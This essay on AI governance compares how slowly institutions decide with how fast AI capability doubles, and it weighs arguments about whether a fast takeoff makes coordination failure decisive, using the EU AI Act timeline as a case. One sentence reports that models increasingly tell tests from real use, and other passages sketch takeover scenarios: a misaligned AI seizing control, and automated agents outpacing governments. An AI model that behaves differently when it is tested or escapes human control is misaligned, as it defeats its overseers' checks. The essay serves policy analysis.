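# Slow institutions and fast AI progress: does a faster takeoff make coordination failure more decisive?

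## What is being compared: decision cycles and the speed of AI progress

Legislatures, regulators, courts, company boards and treaty conferences often take years to turn a concern into a rule that works, while the most capable AI systems change noticeably within months. People who study AI governance disagree about what follows from this difference. They disagree most sharply about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last days to months, and a gradual one years to decades. Nobody knows which will happen, or whether either will.

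Several frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) compete with one another, and governments compete too. Speed therefore matters more than it would if one careful company were building all the AI. This competition produces structural risk, which arises from the incentives and relations among actors rather than from one actor's malice or one system's fault. Suppose two developers would each like three more months to test a new model. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other and both release something safer. But each fears that the other will release first, so both skip the tests. This is a coordination failure, an outcome worse for all the parties than one they could have reached by acting together. A binding agreement would have prevented it, as would a regulator who imposed the same three months on both, but either remedy takes time to set up.

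### The five stages of a decision

A decision cycle is the time between an institution first noticing a problem and its response taking effect. It has five stages: notice, deliberation, adoption, implementation and enforcement. For example, parents see near misses at a road crossing outside a school and complain to the town (notice). A committee orders a traffic count, hears from residents and weighs a crossing guard against traffic lights (deliberation). The council votes for the lights and the money to pay for them (adoption). A contractor digs up the road and installs the lights (implementation), and the police fine drivers who run them (enforcement). The vote alone does not make the crossing any safer. If the complaint arrives in January, the vote takes place in September and the lights are installed the next spring, the cycle lasts more than a year, even though the councillors debated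 for only a few evenings.

With AI, the first stage can already be slow. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. The review came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date, and judged it only plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

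### Cultural lag, the Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The American sociologist William Ogburn coined the term "cultural lag" in 1922. He argued that tools and machines change first and that customs, laws and beliefs adjust later, with a period of maladjustment in between. Cars, the usual example, were on the streets for some time before wider roads and traffic rules followed. John Mueller objected in 1938 that the idea compared things with no common measure, across gaps that nobody could time. C. Wright Mills added in 1959 that talk of lag presents a judgement about what ought to have changed as a statement about the order of events. Comparing two durations, as the calculation below does, answers Mueller's objection but not Mills's, because measuring a delay cannot establish that a law should have changed.

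David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), described a different difficulty. People can easily steer a technology while it is young, but they cannot foresee its effects, and by the time the effects are plain, the technology is entrenched and hard to change. Slow institutions are not the main cause of this "Collingridge dilemma", since even a government that could legislate overnight would not know what to enact in the early phase.

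The "pacing problem" is the tendency of law and regulation to fall behind a technology that changes faster than they do. Larry Downes wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. The law professor Gary Marchant gave nanotechnology as an example in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Fifteen years earlier, he had sat in discussions where some participants insisted on binding law, yet the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology when he wrote. Marchant preferred soft law, such as codes of conduct and private standards, because institutions can adopt and revise it quickly. But when he and a colleague collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI, they found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for making sure that the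 programme delivered what it promised. Much soft law is fast partly because it leaves out the fifth stage of the decision cycle.

Another remedy is to complete the slow stages in advance. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, proposes that Congress give an expert agency firm deadlines, with default rules that take effect automatically if the agency misses a deadline, as Congress did for hazardous waste. Such a default is an advance commitment, meaning a rule, power or agreement settled before the event that triggers it, so that no new decision is needed when the event occurs.

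The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), prepared with help from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems gain capabilities rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, except that the early phase is now very short. The report adds that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. In an article that the newsletter Transformer mentions in *A deal not worth making*, Bengio and the report's two lead writers explained that they had issued an early update because AI was moving too fast for an annual report.

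### How fast AI is moving

The most widely used measure of pace is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length means the time a skilled human needs to do the task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

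So a two-hour horizon measures how difficult a task the system can complete, not how long it can run unattended. An agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. The horizon also doesn't apply to all office work that takes two hours, because the test tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people, messy goals and knowledge of what happened last week. METR compares the people who set the human standard to new hires or freelancers who do not know the project.

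The doubling time is how long a chosen measure of AI capability takes to double. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, estimated it at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the possible faster doubling time at four months. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it reported a doubling time since 2024 of 89 days, compared with 109 days on the old set. That twenty-day difference came from the choice of tasks, not from any change in AI, and gives a fair idea of how precise these numbers are. In March 2026, METR also corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements. Four months is a reasonable round figure for the recent doubling time, though it is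 at the slow end of these estimates.

By spring 2026 the measure was reaching its limit. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Fox had anticipated this problem in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, when the longest horizon was 12 hours, because longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and validate. Other evidence is needed to tell whether progress has sped up since spring 2026.

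Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small METR team studied Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the team's conclusions, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and thought that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research probably accounted for most of the current acceleration.

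Some acceleration at Anthropic looks likely, but its size is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when other developers' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, as KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He defended them by saying the details could help others go faster, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Nor does the estimate justify halving the four-month figure,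 because it is based on a benchmark index, not a time horizon.

### Doublings per cycle

With both speeds expressed in time, one can divide one by the other:

*doublings per cycle = length of the decision cycle ÷ doubling time*

If the result is *n*, the chosen measure of capability grows by a factor of 2ⁿ while the institution is deciding. A law that takes 36 months spans about 5 doublings at the older pace of one every seven months, and the time horizon grows about 35-fold. At one doubling every four months, the same law spans 9 doublings, and the growth is 512-fold. A government order that takes effect within three weeks spans only about 0.2 of a doubling at the four-month pace, so AI ends the period about 1.1 times as capable by this measure as when it began. Thirty-six months is a realistic figure, since the EU's AI Act took longer than that to go from proposal in April 2021 to entry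 into force in August 2024. The six months in the table comes from one US senator's plan, which Kornbluh reports would give federal agencies that long to publish AI safety standards.

| Decision cycle | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 0.1 doublings (1.1-fold) | 0.2 (1.1-fold) | 0.2 (1.2-fold) |
| 6 months | 0.9 (1.8-fold) | 1.5 (2.8-fold) | 2.1 (about 4-fold) |
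| 36 months | 5.1 (35-fold) | 9 (512-fold) | 12.3 (about 5,100-fold) |

Uncertainty about the doubling time barely affects the top row, but it changes the answer more than a hundredfold in the bottom row. A legislature that starts on a three-year law can therefore expect a large change but has very poor knowledge of how large. From a horizon of two hours, roughly o3's level, 35-fold growth leads to tasks of 70 working hours, and 512-fold growth leads to tasks of about half a working year. METR's present tasks could not confirm either result, since their 16-hour limit is only three doublings above two hours.

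The calculation also leaves out how dangerous the added capability is. A system that handles tasks 35 times as long is not 35 times as dangerous. Some dangers may depend on a particular ability that a system either has or lacks. In that case, five doublings might pass without harm, or the fifth of a doubling over the three weeks the order took might be enough to produce that ability.

The doubling time may also change partway through a cycle. Suppose it is four months for the first half of a 36-month cycle. If it then falls to two months, the cycle contains 13.5 doublings instead of 9, and the factor is about 11,600 instead of 512. If it lengthens to eight months, there are 6.75 doublings and the factor is about 108. Bengio and colleagues consider a slowdown, a steady pace and a dramatic acceleration all plausible up to 2030. The case for acceleration is that AI now helps to build AI. Cotra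 (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that researchers' labour is only one input to progress, alongside computing power, so doubling the overall pace implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers, perhaps tenfold. Better models would then speed them up further. She grants that each new idea takes more work to find than the last, which works against acceleration, and that her figure is very uncertain. If the speed-up from better models far outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, a constant doubling time is the wrong model, and the world is heading into something like a fast takeoff.

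Finally, a well-drafted law need not be rewritten at each doubling. A duty to test models before release or to report serious incidents applies whether a model's horizon is two hours or two hundred, though the tests themselves will need updating. A rule that names a fixed technical threshold becomes outdated much sooner. Nine doublings per cycle is therefore a problem mainly for rules whose content depends on what AI could do when they were drafted.

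The outcome depends on whether an institution finishes its decision within the response window, which is the time between a warning that could prompt action and the point after which action no longer changes the outcome. A faster takeoff would presumably shorten that window, but it does not by itself shorten the decision cycle. This could make coordination failure more decisive, by making it both more likely and more harmful, or it could make it irrelevant, because events would settle the outcome before any institution could have played a part. The shorter window alone is not enough to show which is right, because that also depends on how long response windows are, how far institutions can shorten their cycles under pressure, and how much they have decided in advance.

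## Two arguments about what speed does to coordination failure

Most of the case that a faster takeoff makes coordination failure more decisive appears in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse. They write about decisions in general, so the last two of these five steps extend their reasoning to coordination:

1. AI that can do the work of human researchers makes technology advance much faster.
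2. Human deliberation and the schedules of institutions speed up far less.
3. Consequential decisions that are hard to reverse therefore arrive closer together, with less time for each.
4. Governments and companies with less time for each decision will more often fail to agree before they need an agreement.
5. A faster takeoff leaves them even less time, and raises the cost of the agreements they miss.

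We can call this the lag argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect fast progress to bring enormous benefits, but think people would struggle to make good decisions at that pace. They do not claim that fast progress would be worse overall than slow progress.

### A century of technology in ten years

The first step depends on how much research AI could do. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows about 4% a year, while the research capacity of AI systems could grow at least 25-fold a year. This is because running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper each year, and developers add roughly 2.5 times as much computing power. Once AI research capacity matches that of humans, total research effort would grow at closer to the AI rate.

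Progress grows more slowly than research effort because the easy discoveries are made first and researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold in a decade to produce a century's worth of progress. In their conservative scenario, it grows fivefold every year, or roughly ten-million-fold over the decade.

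The writer Kevin Kelly has objected to similar forecasts, arguing that faster thinking soon has to wait for slower processes, according to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to one chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required growth tenfold, and they point out that mathematics and computer science need few physical experiments. Their allowance assumes that more research effort can make up for slow laboratory work. If some experiments can't be sped up at all, extra thinking won't produce their results sooner. But the lag argument could hold even with a much smaller speed-up, because an institution that takes three years to act would have trouble even if technology moved only three times as fast as it does now.

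The second step matters because if everything sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner with the same results. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate what happens when people don't speed up by imagining the developments of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and the Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo.

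They also give a version in which the century lasts its normal length but everyone is awake for only 1 hour 40 minutes a day, a tenth of the usual time. New weapons and industries appear on their historical dates, but people have a tenth of the time to understand them, argue about them and negotiate.

Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the negotiations over Cuba. He later wrote that if the American side had had only 24 hours to decide, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is one participant's opinion about something that did not happen, but it bears directly on step 4. The crisis was a coordination problem because a nuclear war would have been worse for both sides than the settlement they reached, and by Kennedy's account, finding that settlement required more than a day.

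### Decisions that cannot wait for better AI

One response to the lag argument is to leave the hard decisions to later, wiser AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. They see little point in searching by hand for drug candidates if AI will soon do it far better, and limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology.

Other problems would arise before the help arrives. A small group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country or an AI company. More capable systems could not then restore the balance of power, because the same group would control them. Preparation can also take years, as it does when treaties and new institutions have to be negotiated. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years, so whoever holds those positions when the takeoff starts will probably still hold them when it ends. Early precedents can last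 too. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

Their most interesting example is an agreement that the parties can reach only while they don't know who will win. Suppose the United States and China each promise that, if they are first to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), they will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country with a 20% chance of controlling everything should prefer a guaranteed 20%, because the expected share is the same and the guarantee removes an 80% chance of getting nothing. Once one country has won, it has no reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such a promise credible would be very hard. If it is possible, a fast takeoff would leave little time to reach an agreement.

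### The single-project argument

The rival argument accepts that institutions are slow and denies that this matters:

1. Coordination failure requires several actors whose choices affect one another.
2. Those actors need time to observe one another and respond.
3. In a fast takeoff, the leading project goes from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable before the others can respond.
4. The outcome then depends on whether that project's AI does what its makers intended, which is a technical question.

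On this view, a treaty conference that meets too late is no more to blame than one that never met, because neither could have affected the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a closely related view as common among people who expect superintelligence. It holds that the future is all or nothing and depends on alignment, meaning whether developers can make AI pursue the goals they intend. If they fail, the AI takes over, and if they succeed, it solves the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this view because some decisions cannot wait.

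Few people state the single-project argument in exactly these four steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, defended something like step 3 in a September 2021 debate with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes the debate as "hard takeoff" against "soft takeoff". A person can believe in a hard takeoff without concluding that coordination is irrelevant.

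Bostrom gave step 3 much of its theoretical support. According to the reading group's guide, he called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count a transition of months, weeks or days as fast, so a three-month takeoff is fast on their scale and moderate on Bostrom's. The single-project argument is much stronger for a takeoff of minutes to days than for one of months, because nobody outside the project could organise much in an afternoon, whereas in three months a rival company could release its own model and a president could sign an order.

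Bostrom models the speed of a takeoff with this equation:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If engineers apply constant effort and recalcitrance is constant, intelligence rises by the same amount every month. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself supplies most of the effort. If effort then grows in proportion to intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If recalcitrance also falls, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not exclude a slow one.

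The guide's author was not persuaded, and used Google as an example of how far an ordinary company is from crossover. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching the web, a search engine that is 10% faster saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes only 1.0005 times as fast. AI already speeds up work at Anthropic by far more than that, but the roughly twofold acceleration that METR estimated there is still far less than a takeoff lasting days would require.

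Bostrom's own hope lies in what people do before the takeoff. According to the blurb for his book *Superintelligence*, humans' one advantage over a future superintelligence is that "we get to make the first move". They may be able to set initial conditions that make an intelligence explosion survivable. If the takeoff lasts minutes to days, people will have no time to prepare further once it starts, so the outcome depends on what they did earlier. This complicates the single-project argument, because governments and companies may or may not coordinate that earlier preparation.

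### Where competition enters

Christiano disputes step 3. He expects cruder versions of powerful AI to come first, because they are easier to build, and to have almost as large an effect. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles within any single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, which governments would notice. Several governments and companies would then have powerful AI before any one project pulled far ahead, and they would have many issues to coordinate on.

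Christiano says the best historical analogy against his argument for a gradual takeoff is the evolution of humans, who became far more capable than chimpanzees in a relatively short time. He replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas developers will select AI systems for usefulness at every stage. He counts nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the rule that a weaker version of a technology comes first. His argument makes a gradual takeoff more plausible, but it cannot rule out another exception.

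Even if one project pulls ahead, competition may have determined whether its AI works as intended. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives an example that counts against step 4, though it does not discuss takeoff speed. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a person. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that system off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. An AI developer that cuts short its safety tests because a rival is a month behind could have a similar failure, which would look technical to anyone who examined only its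 immediate cause.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the analogy of an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off. On one interpretation of the First World War, Europe's railways made war more likely because their interlocking timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise completely or not at all, even though the trains worked as designed. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. If this interpretation is right, speed contributed to a disaster that several governments jointly caused and that many of them may not have wanted.

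Step 2 assumes that interaction takes time, but how much time depends on who is interacting, as AI researcher Andrew Critch argues in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). RAAPs are processes that continue regardless of who carries out each step, just as a group walking to a restaurant keeps going when one member wanders off. Critch believes that competition between companies could be such a process and could lead to human extinction in both slow and fast takeoffs.

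He tells a story in which two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons and retaliate automatically. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone before anybody has negotiated anything. In another, a company releases software that lets automated organisations bargain for profit. Five are operating by day 30, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. Governments respond slowly because, unlike a pandemic, the new organisations appear to be doing good. By the time people recognise the danger, they depend on these organisations too much to stop them.

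Critch invented these stories, so they are not evidence that such events are likely, but they do show that a fast takeoff can involve more than one project. Software systems can compete with each other, and leave everyone worse off, in far less time than diplomats need to arrange a meeting. Critch also observes that a slow war gives people more chances to make peace than a very fast one, which supports the lag argument.

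### Two meanings of "more decisive"

"More decisive" can mean that coordination is more likely to fail. It can also mean that successful coordination would change the outcome more. Write *p* for the probability of failure, and *D* for how much better the outcome would be if coordination succeeded:

*expected loss from coordination failure = p × D*

The lag argument claims that a faster takeoff raises both the probability of coordination failure, *p*, and the loss if coordination fails, *D*. But *p* can rise while *D* falls. Suppose that a faster takeoff raises *p* from 50% to 90% but lowers *D* from 10 to 4, in arbitrary units. Failure becomes almost twice as likely, but the expected loss falls from 5 to 3.6.

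A takeoff could be so fast that coordination is certain to fail (*p* = 1), even though successful coordination would have made an enormous difference. Similarly, a patient who lives six hours from the nearest hospital may have no chance of reaching it in time for an operation that would have saved them. Evidence that institutions are too slow therefore does not establish the single-project argument. Its defenders also have to show that *D* is close to zero, meaning that even a joint response that arrived in time would have changed the outcome very little.

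The answer may differ before and after takeoff begins. Beforehand, its speed affects the chance of failure mainly by changing the warnings people receive. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* that if takeoff is going to be fast, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now. In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems show up first in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. Legislators who wait for a visible problem would be more likely to act too late if takeoff is fast.

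*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* suggests an opposite effect, that a sudden takeoff may offer a clearer moment to stop and check for danger. Before the first nuclear test, there was a clear moment to stop and ask whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A risk that mounts in small steps has no such moment, and researchers may take each step without examining where the steps lead. The post calls this a guess from very few examples. The effect also depends on people knowing which project is about to cross the threshold, and a sudden takeoff might give them no way of telling. On balance, a faster takeoff probably makes failure beforehand more likely, though no one could estimate by how much.

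The value of coordinating successfully before takeoff is easier to judge. The less anyone can do during a takeoff, the more the outcome depends on what they did earlier. Even if the outcome depended only on whether the leading developer's AI works as intended, an earlier agreement that let the developer finish its tests could determine whether it does. So for the period before takeoff, the premises of the single-project argument support the claim that a faster takeoff makes coordination failure more decisive.

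After the takeoff begins, coordination is more likely to fail when there is less time, but the value of success depends on who can still affect events. *D* is near zero if one project is already beyond everyone else's influence, but it may be very large if several companies and governments have powerful AI and are competing, as in Critch's stories.

Time may also be more useful during a takeoff than before one. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out a case for giving up some of the years before takeoff in exchange for a longer takeoff. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise consider starting the intelligence explosion earlier to stretch it out, alongside more familiar proposals to slow development. This trade makes sense if institutions would waste the earlier years anyway, but it is a bad one for an agreement that takes ten years to negotiate, or one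 that the parties would sign only while they did not know who was ahead.

### The window test

A response counts only if whatever remains of the decision cycle when the warning comes fits within the response window:

*length of the whole cycle − part already complete ≤ response window*

The table applies this test to institutions that start from nothing. The lengths are illustrative, not estimates of an actual takeoff.

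| Decision cycle | Window of 4 years | Window of 1 year | Window of 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | Fits, with about 47 months to spare | Fits, with about 11 months to spare | Fits, with about 10 weeks to spare |
| 8 months | Fits, with 40 months to spare | Fits, with 4 months to spare | Late by 5 months |
| 39 months | Fits, with 9 months to spare | Late by 27 months | Late by 36 months |

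When the window shrinks from four years to one, only the slowest institution can no longer act in time. At three months, the middle one can't either. An institution can therefore be unaffected over a wide range of takeoff speeds and then become too slow, so a faster takeoff doesn't make every institution a little less useful.

Spare time lets an institution try again when its first attempt goes wrong, as first attempts often do. In four years, an institution with a three-week cycle could try nearly 70 measures in succession, one with an eight-month cycle could try six, and one with a 39-month cycle could try only one. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about institutions having too few attempts, since institutions usually learn by trial and error.

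The institution with the 39-month cycle can still meet a three-month window if it has completed 36 months of the process before the warning. It might already have passed a law and hired inspectors, so that a minister need only activate the powers. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI having automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. This could shorten the notice stage, because governments would not have to argue over whether anything unusual was happening.

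The same reasoning led Zwetsloot and Dafoe to recommend building norms and institutions in calm times. They feared that countries would otherwise be debating how to deliberate when they should be debating what to do. An agreement takes at least as long as its slowest party needs to approve it. If one government can approve it in three weeks and the other needs 39 months, the agreement takes 39 months. If three governments each need eight months and each starts only after the previous one finishes, it takes two years.

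The response window runs from the first clear warning to the point after which action is useless, so its length can differ from that of the takeoff. Suppose a clear warning comes two years before a takeoff begins and action remains useful until one month after. The window is then 25 months, whether the takeoff lasts two months or ten years, and an eight-month cycle fits into it three times. A faster takeoff shortens the window only if it delays the warning or brings forward the point after which action is useless. It may do both, but the size of those shifts matters more than the speed itself.

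A government that skips deliberation to meet a deadline may pass the window test and still make things worse. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) includes reducing turbulence among its aims for policy on superintelligence. A reader's summary, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, explains this as avoiding both rushed regulation and adaptation so slow that conditions have changed again by the time it is complete. People usually discover how long a window was only after it has closed, so they cannot tell in advance how long they can deliberate.

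### Could AI advisers speed institutions up?

The lag argument depends on institutions staying slow, but the same AI that speeds up research could also help governments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to forecast events, check facts and predict the effects of policies, in some cases better than any person. They imagine AI diplomats that could exchange secret information, work out a deal acceptable to both sides, and then forget everything except the deal. This might let two governments that are afraid to reveal their weaknesses reach an agreement that human negotiators could not.

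Such help could greatly shorten notice and deliberation, but it is harder to see how it would shorten the other stages as much. Suppose 27 months of the 39-month cycle are fixed steps, such as waiting for a parliamentary session, giving the public time to comment and training inspectors. If AI made the remaining 12 months of analysis and drafting ten times as fast, they would take 1.2 months, but the full cycle would still take 28.2 months and miss a one-year window. To meet that window, the fixed steps would have to take 10.8 months or less.

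Some of these steps are slow because they give a decision its legitimacy. An AI system could summarise ten thousand public comments in a minute, but people still need time to find out about a proposal and write the comments. If a parliament approved an AI-drafted law before its members understood it, voters would have good reason to object. Other schedules are merely habits, and a legislature can drop them in an emergency. Past emergencies can help show how many it can drop.

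Human judgement also remains a limit wherever humans make the final decision. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's view, officials may be slow to trust AI advice, or may accept only the parts they already agree with, much as they now choose human advisers partly for loyalty. When the two wrote, British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most capable models. Governments can fix that problem by changing their procurement rules and training staff early. Conflicting advice from rival advisers would be harder to deal with, because politicians would still have to decide which to believe.

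The companies that governments are trying to regulate also get AI advice. If a developer uses AI to shorten its product cycle from six months to one while a regulator shortens its own cycle from 39 months to 28, the regulator falls further behind despite being faster than before. Better advice therefore weakens but does not refute the second step of the lag argument, and it helps most where a government has already removed the fixed delays.

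### What the cases could show

Historical cases can test the arguments' assumptions about institutions better than their assumptions about AI, because none of the cases is an AI takeoff. The lag argument would gain support if institutions often finished their response too late when an earlier one would probably have changed the result, especially if similar institutions failed more often when they had less time. Cases where institutions under pressure cut their usual process from years to weeks, without making much worse decisions, would count against it.

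The single-project argument would gain support from a case in which one company or government settled the matter before anyone else could respond, and agreement among the others would have changed nothing. It would lose support if that actor made its choice because of what its competitors were doing. Extra months would help only if people failed to coordinate because they lacked time, rather than because they wanted different things.

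Advance commitments are the most useful comparison. If a rule took years to adopt but was in place when a crisis came and worked within days, then the long decision cycle did not prevent a fast response, and coordination before the crisis helped determine the outcome.

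## The EU AI Act, from proposal to first enforcement

The European Union's AI Act is the best-documented case of a legislature writing AI rules from scratch. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws and enforces some of them, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states vote, then had to agree on a single text. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for the most capable models on 2 August 2026, 63 months after its proposal. In that time, METR's time horizon would double about nine times at the older seven-month pace.

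| Date | Step | Months since proposal | A leading AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 | GPT-3 |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach political agreement | 32 | GPT-4 |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for general-purpose models | 51 | o3 |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers begin | 63 | Claude Fable 5 |
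| 24 August 2026 | Commission sends its first formal information requests | 64 | Claude Fable 5 |

The last column involves some judgement, because benchmarks rank models differently and OpenAI released GPT-5 only five days after the August 2025 duties began. The overall change is still clear. GPT-3 could continue text that a user had started, but by the time the Commission had its powers, it needed to ask how AI agents had broken into other companies' computers.

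The AI Act passed slowly even by EU standards. It took almost 38 months from proposal to signature in June 2024. Parliament's statistics for its 2014–2019 term show that laws agreed at first reading, the usual route and the one the Act followed, took about 18 months on average. The full process was longer, since the Commission had published a white paper on AI for comment in February 2020.

Negotiation took up only part of the 63 months. The last 24 came after the Act had become law, because legislators had staggered its start dates to give companies and regulators time to prepare. A quicker deal would have started that two-year period sooner but would not have shortened it.

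### What the wait did to the text

The 2021 proposal covered AI systems built for particular purposes, such as assessing whether an offender is likely to reoffend. As Tekla Emborg pointed out in Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023), the proposal did not define general-purpose AI, the category that includes the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months after the proposal. Negotiators were still arguing over rules for general-purpose models in the final weeks before the December 2023 deal, while companies lobbied to keep these models out of the Act.

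The delay helped in this respect. At the average pace, Parliament and the Council would have finished in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and the new law would have barely covered the technology people were about to argue over. Because the text was still open, negotiators could add a chapter on general-purpose models. All providers must now document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes as risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control and AI-assisted cyberattacks.

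The EU relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, to decide which models the chapter covers. The Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Act itself presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times as much, pose systemic risk.

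In 2023 this was a reasonable proxy, because developers made better models mainly by training bigger ones. But in September 2024, six weeks after the Act entered into force, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that gives better answers when it computes for longer before replying. Computing done while a model is in use does not count towards a training threshold. Suppose two companies each train a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and one runs its model a hundred times longer on every question. That model may be far more capable, yet both remain below the threshold for systemic risk.

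The problem matters less for the leading developers, whose best models exceed the threshold anyway, than for companies just below it. Legislators also expected the threshold to become outdated, so they let the Commission change it through a delegated act and designate a model below it if the model's capabilities warrant it. Emborg explains that a delegated act avoids the full legislative procedure and takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. She acknowledges some loss of democratic legitimacy, but thinks the right to object, and to revoke the power altogether, limits that loss.

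### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The Act's longest chapter concerns "high-risk" systems, such as software used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. It sets general requirements and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply. The law firm Cooley reports that key standards were still missing as the 2 August 2026 start date approached, so companies did not know how to show that their products complied.

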